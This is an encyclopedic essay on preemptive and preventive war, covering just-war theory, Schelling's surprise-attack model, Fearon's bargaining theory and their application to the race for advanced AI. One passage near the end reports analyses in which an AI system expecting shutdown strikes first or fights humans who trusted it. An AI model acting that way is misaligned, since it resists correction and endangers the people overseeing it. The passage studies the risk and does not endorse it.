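# Preemptive and preventive war, and the logic of striking first in AI competition

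## Preemptive and preventive war: definitions, law and morality

Preemptive war and preventive war are the two forms of anticipatory war, in which a state attacks an adversary that has not attacked it. A state strikes preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, usually within days or weeks. It fights a preventive war when it expects no attack soon but fears that the adversary is growing stronger and would rather fight now than later on worse terms. Politicians often use the two terms interchangeably. Lawyers and moral philosophers mostly distinguish them, because they tend to allow some preemptive attacks and condemn nearly all preventive ones. The distinction comes from the study of wars between states, and since 2025 writers on AI policy have applied it to the race for advanced AI, in which one country might attack or sabotage another's project before it succeeds.

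In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war as a strategy in which a state uses military force to stop the balance of power from shifting toward a rival. The declining state's leaders fear weaker bargaining leverage, growing demands from the rival, and perhaps a later war at worse odds. The immediate dispute is secondary. Leaders preempt, by contrast, when they think an attack is imminent and want the advantage of striking first.

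A government that preempts would also prefer no war at all but thinks one is coming whatever it does, while a government that chooses prevention wants war even though it could have peace for now. The second government may still want the other side to begin. In Levy's reading, German leaders in 1914 wanted war to block a rising Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. A fully believable promise from the adversary not to attack this year would remove the reason for a preemptive strike but not the reason for a preventive war.

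Both definitions depend on what leaders expect, so the attacker's belief determines the classification, even if it is false. If leaders strike first because they wrongly think that enemy bombers will take off at dawn, their attack is preemptive. A government that claims an attack is imminent while its own leaders expect none for years is using a pretext. The classification does not determine whether the attack was right, since leaders can form a sincere belief carelessly.

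### Three cases

Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967 is the usual example of preemption. In the three weeks before it, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) thinks it unlikely that Egypt intended to start the war itself, but the strike was still preemptive if Israel's leaders expected an attack. Part of their problem looked more like prevention, because Israel's position would get worse each week even without fighting. Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel could match it only by calling up reservists, whom it could not keep in uniform for long.

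Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is easier to classify as preventive, because no Iraqi attack was near and Iraq had no bomb. Levy treats the raid as a response to an approaching threshold, the point at which a rival gains much more military power in one step. The strike was also limited, since Israel wanted to destroy the reactor and did not need a war with Iraq. The rule that states acting preventively want war therefore holds better for preventive wars than for single raids, whose planners must allow for retaliation but do not seek it.

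The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a preventive war, though it was called preemptive. The Bush administration's strategy document of September 2002 invoked the right to preempt an imminent attack, then argued that the concept of imminence had to be adapted to terrorists and hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction. Walzer objected that same month, in an article summarised in Wilson Quarterly's *Debating Preemptive War*, that nobody expected an Iraqi attack in the coming days, so "the war that is being discussed is preventive, not preemptive." The later discovery that Iraq had no such weapons does not change the classification, because the fear was about what Iraq might do in future. Governments still favour the term "preemptive". Israel's military used it for the attack on Iran in June 2025, as the Israel Democracy Institute notes. In *Neither preemptive nor legal*, Brincat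 and Naranjo Cáceres (2026) reject the label for the joint US-Israeli strikes that followed.

### Levy's criticism of the concept

Levy has reservations about the term "preventive war". It names a war after one of its causes, which confuses attempts to explain why the war happened. It also leaves unclear how strong the preventive motive has to be. If the motive must be sufficient to cause war by itself, he can think of no war that qualifies. If it need only be necessary, the term is misleading when other conditions were also necessary, as they were when Israel attacked Egypt in 1956. He therefore treats prevention as a strategy that states adopt, or as one motive among several, and uses "preventive war" only as shorthand for a war in which that motive was the primary cause. Under this approach, the question about Iraq in 2003 is how much fear of a future Iraqi weapon contributed to the decision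 to go to war, which evidence can help answer, rather than which label fits the war.

Levy also objects to definitions that are too broad. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon includes action against any grave threat to national security, which can include a loss of prestige. The historian Paul Schroeder includes wars that states fight to rescue a collapsing international order. Levy argues that if all of these share a name, scholars can no longer tell which cause led to a war. His own definition covers only military responses to an adverse shift in military power. A declining state may also build up its arms, look for allies, revive its economy or turn to covert action. Levy excludes these responses, though he grants that they have the same aim. By his definition, a government that secretly disables a rival's weapons laboratory has a preventive motive but is not waging preventive war.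 Proposals to sabotage AI projects also fall outside the definition.

### The legal line

The traditional test comes from a border incident in 1837, when British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, and the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, never agreed about the facts but did agree on a standard, as the political scientist Michael Doyle recounted at a discussion published as Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008): the need for force must be overwhelming and leave no choice of means and no moment for deliberation. Lawyers usually divide the test into necessity (nothing but force will do), imminence (the attack is too close to leave time for anything else) and proportionality (the response goes no further than the danger requires).

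The United Nations Charter of 1945 appears stricter. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted. Read literally, Article 51 requires a state to wait until it is attacked. Some lawyers argue that the word "inherent" preserves the older customary right, which allows a state to use force against an imminent attack within the *Caroline* limits. Neither reading lets a state start a preventive war on its own authority. The Security Council, however, can authorise preventive measures, from sanctions to invasion, if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member uses its veto.

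The philosopher Randall Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, disputes that the law is so clear. The Charter never describes Article 51 as the only exception to the ban, and its drafters wanted some ambiguity, so he concludes that preventive war is neither clearly illegal nor clearly legal. These are weak grounds for permitting preventive war, because a general prohibition with one stated exception would do very little if states could add their own exceptions.

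### Walzer's argument

Walzer begins with the case European statesmen once made for preventive war, based on the balance of power. They argued that the balance protects the liberty of nations and is worth defending even at some loss. In their view, fighting early, before the balance tips, brings smaller losses than fighting late, and a state that waits can avoid war only by giving up its liberty. One can object, also by weighing gains against losses, that power shifts constantly, so states that reason this way will fight endless useless wars. Walzer finds both arguments plausible but does not think calculation can decide between them, since one would have to know how the wars that nobody fought would have turned out.

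Walzer therefore asks what it means for a state to be under threat. He argues that someone must be threatening it through acts that reveal an intention to injure. Fear is not enough, even when sensible people share it, and neither is a mere increase in another state's power. In 1700 the Spanish offered their throne to a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis had a long record of aggression and refused to rule out a union of the two crowns, so a British-led alliance went to war to stop him. Half a century later, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel drew on this episode to argue that preventive war is legitimate against a state that has a record of ambition, makes a formidable gain in power and refuses to give guarantees. Vattel then admitted that the allies had been too suspicious. Walzer thinks Britain and Austria should have responded to the closer bond between France and Spain by strengthening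 their own ties, after which the allies could have waited to see what Louis did.

Walzer rejects every purely preventive attack because it kills soldiers who are doing nothing wrong. Soldiers massing for an attack serve an aggressive purpose, so the people they threaten may fight them. But when a country might become dangerous only years from now, an attacker who kills its soldiers does so because of a hostility that Walzer calls "prospective and imaginary". The objection holds even if the attacker's forecast is careful, because it concerns what the victims have done.

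Walzer also thinks Webster's rule is too strict. It permits little more than a reflex, and a state can be in grave danger well before the last moment. He draws the line at "sufficient threat", which has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk. He doesn't specify how many days away an attack must be. Unlike Vattel's rule, which looked to a ruler's past record and future strength, Walzer's requires present signs of hostility and preparation.

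He thinks no list of acts can settle the matter, because so much depends on context, but he excludes boasts and insults. He also excludes the military preparation that belongs to an ordinary arms race, "unless it violates some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". A build-up that breaks such a limit can count as threatening, but hostile intent and the danger of delay must still be shown. The later discussion of sabotage covers whether a race to build AI could ever meet the test.

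The events of 1967 illustrate the test. Egypt put its forces on maximum alert on 14 May, expelled the United Nations force four days later and announced on 22 May that it was closing the Straits. On 29 May President Nasser declared that if war came, Egypt's goal would be the destruction of Israel. Jordan placed its army under Egyptian command the next day, and Iraq then joined the alliance. Diplomacy was making no progress, and Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised. Walzer judges the Israeli strike legitimate although Egypt probably had no immediate plan to attack, so he approves of a first strike that Webster's rule would forbid. In general, he holds that a state may use force against a threat of war when holding back would seriously risk its territory or independence.

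In a 2006 preface, Walzer argued that preventive force short of full war is permissible against a brutal regime that has committed aggression or massacre and may do so again. Such force includes the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones that contained Iraq between 1991 and 2003. All of these involved force or the threat of it, and Walzer thinks them permissible although international law treats some of these measures as acts of war, because they do not bring the unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences of a full war. This justification would therefore be much weaker for an operation that could easily set off such a war.

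### Critics and replies

Dipert complains that philosophers have asked which facts would justify a war but neglected what governments can know about those facts. He would permit a preventive attack when the threat endangers the nation's existence, the enemy will eventually attack without justification, waiting seriously raises the risk, and the government has strong objective grounds for believing all of this. On this view, urgency does not matter in itself. Waiting is valuable because people are fallible and usually learn more over time, so a government with God's foreknowledge would not have this reason to wait. In his rough formula, J ∝ P × H × W, the justifiability of war (J) rises with the probability of the enemy's attack (P), the harm it would do (H), and the danger of waiting (W), provided that each exceeds some minimum.

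Dipert imagines a country about to acquire a weapon that could destroy its neighbour. The neighbour knows that the country will one day use the weapon unjustly, cannot find out when, and could stop it now with few deaths on either side. It is hard to insist that the neighbour must wait, but the example depends almost entirely on the neighbour knowing what the country will do. Dipert requires nearly certain evidence from sources with a good record, and expects few cases to qualify, though he is hopeful that satellites and electronic surveillance will produce more.

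Dipert also used computer simulations to test how many mistaken attacks a policy of prevention could tolerate. Two players met repeatedly in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by attacking but both do better if neither does. The baseline players retaliated when attacked and occasionally attacked at random. The preventive players also sometimes attacked when the opponent was going to attack within the next move or two, and they struck by mistake in between 1% and 20% of cases. They often did better than the baseline players, and with some settings total destruction fell as well. When mistaken attacks went much above 10%, total destruction rose. He warns that this figure is highly sensitive to the payoffs. A more basic problem is that the program gave the preventive players information about their opponents' future moves, which real governments do not have.

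A defender of Walzer can agree that knowledge is central but ask how a government would get it. Dipert's example is a neighbour who has attacked your family before, has sworn to do so again and has just taken delivery of a mortar. The neighbour has already shown his intent and made preparations, so Walzer's test would probably let you act. The two philosophers disagree only when outward signs are missing and a government has to trust its own assessment. Iraq is a discouraging precedent. Dipert thought it rational to be morally certain that Iraq had chemical weapons, though he doubted that these alone could justify a war and found the nuclear and biological case too weak. He suggests foreign opinion as a check, because a government that cannot persuade like-minded countries with their own intelligence services has probably not met the standard. Yet he considered the support of Britain, Italy,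 Spain and Poland probably sufficient in 2003, so the check would not have caught the error about chemical weapons.

In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Ezekiel Vergara proposes replacing imminence with certainty as the test for preemption. He compares two situations in which a state can defend itself only by striking at once. In the first, its rival has a 5% chance of attacking in three days; in the second, a 95% chance of attacking in ten years. An imminence rule seems to favour force in the first situation and forbid it in the second, and Vergara thinks it should be the other way round. He suspects that the rule reflects what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "bias towards the near", the habit of caring less about something merely because it is further off. Vergara defines preemption as a response to a highly certain threat and prevention as a response to an uncertain one.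 He still holds that prevention is unjustified, because it harms people who have violated no rights in order to avert an attack that may never come. He leaves open how certain a threat must be to justify preemption.

The 5% case counts against a crude rule of imminence, but Walzer has no such rule, and a remote chance of attack hardly amounts to manifest intent. The 95% case is more troubling for him. It depends on the stipulation that the state must strike today, when in practice ten years would allow time for alliances, rearmament, negotiation or a change of government on the other side. A 95% forecast would have to account for all that, and it is difficult to see what intelligence could support it. Vergara accepts that such certainty may be impossible to establish in practice and replies that this does not refute the distinction. Perhaps so, but under the new vocabulary a strike ten years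 in advance would count as preemption, which would hide the motive that Levy wants to isolate.

Doyle argues that the *Caroline* standard is too strict and the Bush doctrine far too loose. He told the Carnegie Council audience that he had found only one historical case close to the *Caroline* standard, Dutch action against Japan in December 1941. He objected that the Bush doctrine let each state act on the threats it perceived. Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* reports his warning that, if every country adopted that doctrine, Pakistan and India or China and Taiwan could end up at war. He proposes four standards, quoted in a Cato Institute review. Lethality is the likely loss of life if the threat remains, and likelihood is the probability that the threat will materialise. Legitimacy covers proportionality, necessity and proper deliberation. Doyle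 uses legality to cover both whether the adversary has broken the law and whether the response stays as close to the law as possible.

Doyle also sets out a procedure for a president who wants to act preventively. The president should first go to Congress and the Security Council, may proceed after an unreasonable veto only with a declaration of war, and must afterwards face national and international inquiries. By these standards, Doyle approves of Israel's attack in 1967 and the American blockade of Cuba in 1962, though he would not have approved an invasion of the island. He condemns the Iraq war because sanctions were working. Much of his position is close to Walzer's, and he borrows Walzer's signs of intent and preparation. The main difference is that Doyle would let a state act unilaterally against a danger still some way off.

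Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, argued against that permission at the same Carnegie Council event. He had met Kim Jong Il in 2000 and heard him make many threats. Koh said a clever lawyer could have used those threats and North Korea's weapons to argue that all four standards were met and justify an immediate attack, which he thought would have been a bad idea. He also feared a cascade in which each state strikes because it expects the others to apply the same test to it. Koh preferred a flat ban, under which a leader who feels compelled to break the law does so knowingly and pleads necessity afterwards. Doyle replied that he would rather hear the arguments before an attack than excuses afterwards.

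Walzer's defenders can use Koh's point against Doyle, but it also applies in part to Walzer. "Manifest", "active" and "greatly" leave plenty of room for a government that wants to fight, and Walzer concedes that his formula leaves much to judgement. It does, however, require conduct that outsiders can observe, such as troop movements, blockades and declared aims, and this is much easier to contest than a private estimate of likelihood. That requirement is weaker protection against weapons that need no visible preparation. In 2002, according to Wilson Quarterly, Walzer acknowledged that weapons of mass destruction may have narrowed the gap between preemption and prevention, and suggested that Israel's 1981 raid might have been both. By Levy's definitions the raid was not preemptive, since Iraq had nothing yet to launch. But a state that waited until a hostile neighbour had a finished bomb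 might see no mobilisation before the attack.

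## Preemption: how fear of a surprise attack can cause a war

When an attack could come without visible preparation, each government has to guess whether its rival is about to strike, and knows that its rival is guessing too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) illustrated the danger with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either man may then fire in self-defence, even though the other was only thinking of defending himself. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can cause a war between two sides that have no quarrel worth fighting over, as long as there is some advantage in going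 first.

Schelling wanted to know whether such fears could lead two people to attack even if they reason correctly, or only if they panic. He first tried listing the fears: the chance that the burglar wants to shoot, the chance that the burglar thinks the householder wants to, and so on endlessly. This failed because each step needed a new guess that wasn't connected to the one before. He then built a model with only a few fixed numbers.

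### Schelling's model

Peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets h, the value of a successful surprise, and its victim gets −h. If both attack, neither achieves surprise and each gets 0. For now h is less than 1, so peace is the best outcome for both sides. Each side also has some probability, P, of attacking when it should not, perhaps through irrationality or accident. Both sides know all these values.

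Suppose side A expects side B to choose restraint. B will still attack by mistake with probability P. If A holds back, it gets 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P. If A attacks, it achieves surprise with probability 1 − P and otherwise gets 0. Holding back is therefore better when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h.

The right-hand side equals h − Ph. The term −Ph appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves 1 − P > h, or P < 1 − h. A's own chance of a mistaken attack doesn't affect the comparison, because A would make that mistake whatever it had decided. The same reasoning applies to B, so peace is stable only if each side's P is below 1 − h. Each side can tolerate a risk of up to 50% from the other if a successful surprise is worth half as much as peace, but only up to 10% if it is worth 0.9 times as much.

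Schelling used h = 0.5 in his examples. The table shows what restraint and attack are worth to each side when the other intends restraint, allowing for mistakes by both.

| P for A | P for B | A: restraint / attack | B: restraint / attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 / 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.40 | Both hold back |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.14 / 0.10 | 0.46 / 0.40 | Both attack |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.10 | Both attack |

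In the middle row, B is the unreliable side, and it is likely enough to attack by mistake that A prefers attacking to peace. B would prefer peace, but it can work out that A will attack, so it attacks as well.

Schelling set out to find a multiplier, in which each side's fear gradually increases the other's. He found none between rational players who know the values. When P is 0.2 for both, each side allows for the other's mistakes and still does best by holding back. Each knows that the other reaches the same conclusion, so neither needs to worry about an attack made out of fear. The risk of attack either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty. If A's P is fixed at 0.2 and B's rises to just under 0.5, restraint is still worth about 0.25 to A and 0.55 to B. If B's P rises slightly above 0.5, both attack and both get nothing.

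Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the sides take turns, with a new risk of a mistaken attack at each turn. Suppose h = 0.5 and the risk is 10% per turn. The total risk is then 47% over six more turns by the rival and 52% over seven, so a side that faces seven will attack at once. A long crisis can therefore be more dangerous than a short one, if each day adds a new chance of a mistaken attack.

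The result depends on Schelling's assumption that two players who both see peace as the best outcome will trust each other enough to choose it. If A were instead sure that B would attack, A should attack too, whatever the value of P, since 0 is better than −h. Schelling admits that his assumption is doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise. Real governments also don't know each other's P or h.

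### Nervousness and false alarms

Gradual escalation returns if people react to fear without making a clear decision. Suppose the householder's hand gets less steady as he becomes more frightened. The burglar notices, becomes more frightened too, and is more likely to shoot, which frightens the householder further. Something similar can happen in a committee whose members would vote to attack at different levels of fear, because each new scare leads a few more of them to do so.

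Schelling also described a version of this process that doesn't require panic. A warning system can fail by missing a real attack or by reporting one that isn't happening. For a given system, the operators can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will want to miss fewer real ones, so it tells its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees the greater danger and loosens its own rules. Both sides' chances of attacking eventually level off if each rises by half a percentage point for every one-point rise in the other, but they keep climbing if each rises by more than one point.

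American and Soviet officials were arguing about this problem when Schelling wrote his model in 1958. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) describes how the American bomber command had begun to keep up to a third of its aircraft on fifteen-minute alert, so that a surprise attack could not catch them on the ground. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a press report that American bombers had taken off because of meteorites and birds on the radar. He imagined Soviet bombers taking off at the same moment, the two fleets sighting each other over the Arctic, and each concluding that war had begun. As a safeguard, American bombers sent up on a warning would fly to a set point and continue only if they received a further order. This protected against an American mistake, but a Soviet radar operator who saw the bombers coming could not know that they would turn back.

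Wilson argues that Schelling took this part of his analysis from the Keynesian economics he had learned in the 1940s rather than from game theory. Keynesian models treated the economy as a system that either absorbs a shock or amplifies it, and Schelling treated deterrence in the same way. In his main version, each side reacts to the other's current state of alert without anticipating the other's response. More foresight would not necessarily stop governments from reacting this way. Schelling also considered two sides that understand each other's warning systems but cannot see how the other has set them, and the same settings are then an equilibrium in which both sides run more risk than they need to. Both could gain by agreeing to respond less readily to alarms, but neither could check that the other had kept the agreement, because the rule for when to fire exists only as an instruction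 to officers.

### Why a side can gain by giving up surprise

A government can change something its rival can see. With h = 0.5 again, suppose P is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. Restraint is worth 0.12 to A and attack 0.20, so A will attack. B expects this and attacks too, and both get 0. Now suppose A visibly loses the ability to surprise B, while B can still surprise A. A would gain nothing by attacking, and restraint would be worth 0.08, so A holds back. Restraint is then worth 0.56 to B, more than the 0.40 it would get by attacking. Both sides gain because A has become weaker. Schelling compares them to business partners who don't quite trust each other and put separate padlocks on the vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

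Nuclear forces can serve the same purpose if they survive an attack. Schelling compares two pairs of gunfighters. In the first pair, either man can kill the other by drawing first. In the second, both would live long enough to shoot back, so they have little reason to draw. In nuclear strategy, the ability to retaliate after a first strike is called second-strike capability. Schelling therefore thought missile submarines would be reassuring if they proved hard to find. He argued that Americans should not want to be the only ones who had them, because a Soviet government confident that its own submarines would survive would have less reason to strike early.

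The same reasoning can be an argument against reducing arsenals. Suppose each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one enemy missile, and the victim needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate. To leave fewer than that, an attacker needs just over 200 missiles against 200, over 800 against 400 and over 2,400 against 800. When both sides have larger arsenals, it is harder for either to become able to disarm the other by cheating or racing. Schelling calls this picture simplified and does not offer it as a general argument for arms races. It leaves out the accidents that larger arsenals might cause, which would raise P.

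### Why preemptive wars are rare

Few wars seem to have begun with a preemptive attack, which suggests that mutual fear does not often cause wars. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found three cases since 1815. An essay published by the Carnegie Council lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967. Levy doubts that the First World War belongs on the list because he regards Germany's motive in 1914 as mainly preventive.

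In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006), the political scientist Dan Lindley counted preemptive and preventive wars together and reached a much larger total. He estimated that they made up 29%, or about 23, of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. His databases did not record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so he could not separate the two kinds. He classified wars largely by whether a state satisfied with the status quo had attacked one that wanted to change it, which is only a rough guide to motive. If Reiter's count is even approximately right, nearly all of Lindley's 23 wars were either preventive or misclassified.

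The Carnegie Council essay argues that preemption is rare because governments can seldom tell whether a rival is mobilising to attack or to defend itself. Levy's explanation is that a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose support at home and abroad. Israel judged that risk worth taking in 1967, when it struck first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, its leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff wanted to strike first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because Israel would need American help and might not get it if it seemed to have started the war. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

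These explanations fit Schelling's model better than the small number of cases might suggest. The political damage from striking first reduces h, so a state can tolerate a high chance of attack before it strikes. In most conventional wars, surprise has also been worth less than a lasting military victory. The record is weaker evidence about a nuclear crisis in which one side thinks a first strike could disarm the other, because none of Reiter's three cases was such a crisis.

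### AI and second-strike capability

AI might raise the value of striking first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that analysts worry about two ways this could happen. AI might locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers precisely enough to destroy them, or it might make possible a missile defence that nothing could get through. With either capability, a state could attack without fearing retaliation.

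The political scientist James Fearon thinks neither is likely. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), covers everything from present systems to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. Better analysis cannot supply information the attacker lacks, such as the result of a coin toss that decides where a launcher goes next.

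The defender could also respond by adding decoys, keeping its command systems off outside networks, or building missiles that change course unpredictably. If the rival's missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could deliver bombs by other routes, including smuggling them into the rival's cities in advance. Fearon points out that Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

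In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach a similar conclusion. They think a cyberattack on the networks that link leaders to their weapons is the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, but they doubt that an attacker could ever be nearly certain of success. Even a 95% effective strike would be a huge gamble, because it would leave ten of 200 warheads.

Fearon makes a good case that a disarming strike would be reckless, but his countermeasures may not keep a crisis calm. They take time to build, and some would alarm the other side. Bombs hidden in a rival's cities restore the threat of retaliation, but they are also well suited to a surprise attack, so a government that found one might well assume an attack was coming. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in an intense crisis, when each side fears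 the other will strike first and even a modest improvement in first-strike ability could increase that fear.

Leaders may believe that AI has made a first strike possible when it hasn't, and act on that belief. Rendall and colleagues warn that such unfounded fears could make states quick to attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantages of developing AGI first are smaller than they look, which limits the incentive to attack, but only to the extent that policymakers agree. A government whose own military tells it that its submarines can now be detected will not be much reassured by a think tank's analysis.

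AI could also raise P by leaving less time to decide. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare, and think weaker nuclear states might even delegate launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers delegation unlikely, partly because AI systems can still be deliberately deceived and have little relevant data to learn from. It still lists machine speed among the ways AI could lead people to choose war. In Schelling's warning model, an officer with three minutes instead of fifteen has to act on weaker evidence or risk acting too late. Better sensors and analysis could offset this by reducing both false alarms and missed attacks. But Schelling showed that a better warning system is not always safer, because some improvements lead governments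 to accept more false alarms than before.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume as Fearon that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, could make crises safer. She thinks the main danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have. Progress in AI is harder to track than missile numbers because it is hidden in code, data and private computing centres. Kreps thinks AGI could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and warn leaders about reactions they had not foreseen. Rivals could build separate systems but test them in the same ways, so that the systems' forecasts would begin to agree. She therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI, as long as governments can see enough of each other's progress through published test results and records of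 computing use.

In the same volume, Miles Brundage objects that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps concedes that a state that is open about its work could lose out to one that is not, so the transparency her argument needs may be hardest to get during a race. In Schelling's terms, Kreps wants each side to know the other's true P and h. This helps if both have been overestimating the danger, but if the true values lie beyond the limit, accurate knowledge gives both sides a reason to attack.

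Some writers on AI use "preemption" differently, to mean releasing an advanced system before a rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff where retaliation is credible, a state that waits survives, and the more destructive a war would be, the less tempting it is to start one. The paper assumes that whoever gets AGI first will dominate everyone else completely, so the loser cannot retaliate and waiting brings no safety. Under that assumption, the severity of a possible disaster no longer affects each competitor's decision to go ahead. Fearon's argument counts against the assumption of total domination, at least where the loser has nuclear weapons.

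In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's 1995 bargaining theory of war to conflict between people and AI systems that have human-level abilities, different goals and enough combined power to compete with states. He argues that the usual causes of peace may be missing, since AI systems are hard to measure and interpret and their abilities may grow in sudden jumps. Rendall and colleagues, citing Goldstein among others, describe how this could produce reciprocal fear. People worry that an AI system will gain the upper hand, the system expects them to shut it down, and each has a reason to act first even if both would prefer to cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar situation as a game in which people either trust an AGI or try to shut it down, and the AGI either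 cooperates or fights. If the AGI would do at least as well by fighting people who trusted it, conflict is the only equilibrium. Schelling's burglar would rather leave, but reassurance cannot help when one side prefers to attack anyway. Where both sides prefer peace, Goldstein's proposals to measure AI capabilities better and cap their growth could reduce the fear, because people would have less reason to expect a sudden loss of control.

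## Prevention: how an expected shift in power can cause a war

Two states that don't fear a surprise attack can still go to war if one of them expects to become much weaker. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) tries to explain why they fight rather than settle. Both governments know beforehand that war is costly, so they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 1, the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to the stronger side and 0.3 to the weaker. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war would.

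The traditional account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks now because its rival may attack later, does not solve this puzzle. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it should offer concessions to avoid one. A later war would also be wasteful, so it is unclear why the declining state should expect one.

Fearon found two main ways in which rational governments could still fail to agree. First, each knows things about its own strength that it cannot credibly reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side even odds. Japan could not explain its confidence without giving away its plans, and the Russians would have had little reason to believe the explanation. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails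 because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later. Fearon traces preventive war to this problem.

### A promise that the rising state cannot keep

A rising state can offer to keep treating its rival generously, but once it is stronger it can get more by threatening war, and no world government will hold it to the old terms. Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over the supply of oil. The problem arises even without doubts about the rival's character, since in his model each government knows exactly what the other wants.

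The following example is a simplified illustration of that model. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period, and each counts a gain one period later as worth d times as much as the same gain today. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 from the next period on. The winner keeps the whole stake for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − d), and war costs the declining state c. Attacking now is therefore worth

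p1/(1 − d) − c.

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it in this period is the whole stake. From the next period on, the rival will offer only just enough to make fighting pointless at the new odds. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + d × max(0, p2/(1 − d) − c).

Let d = 0.9, p1 = 0.6 and c = 1. An attack is then worth 5 to the declining state, which will attack if p2 is going to fall below about 0.54. If p2 will be 0.5, for example, peace is worth at most 4.6 to it. If the war would also cost the rising state 1, that state could expect 3 from fighting. A permanent 60–40 split in the declining state's favour would give the two sides 6 and 4, so both would prefer it to war. But both know that in the next period the rising state will be able to demand 60% for itself and will do so.

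Making war more damaging changes little at first. If c rises from 1 to 4, the threshold falls from about 0.54 to 0.51, because the declining state's threat to fight later also becomes weaker. If c is 5 or more, an attack is worth no more than owning everything for one period, so no shift in power can justify it. This limit assumes that the worst outcome of peace is to get nothing. A government that expects subjugation or massacre, and counts that as worse than nothing, might attack even when c is 5 or more.

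The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. With c = 1, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.5 in one step. If the same fall comes in two equal steps, the rising state can offer just enough at each step to prevent an attack. *War as a Commitment Problem* shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in one period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the declining state bears the cost of war only once, so a patient government gives it little weight against an endless stream of gains. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fixed share of everything the winner will ever receive. If that share is a fifth, the chance of winning has to drop by more than 25 percentage points in one step before a patient state attacks. If it is a half, no drop is large enough. The six-point drop in the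 example therefore doesn't show how easily real wars start.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works in the same way. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first, and so shifts the odds against itself. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, patient states can't keep any peaceful bargain when striking first rather than second raises the chance of victory by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been that large. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet their countries had been at peace for years with the same weapons.

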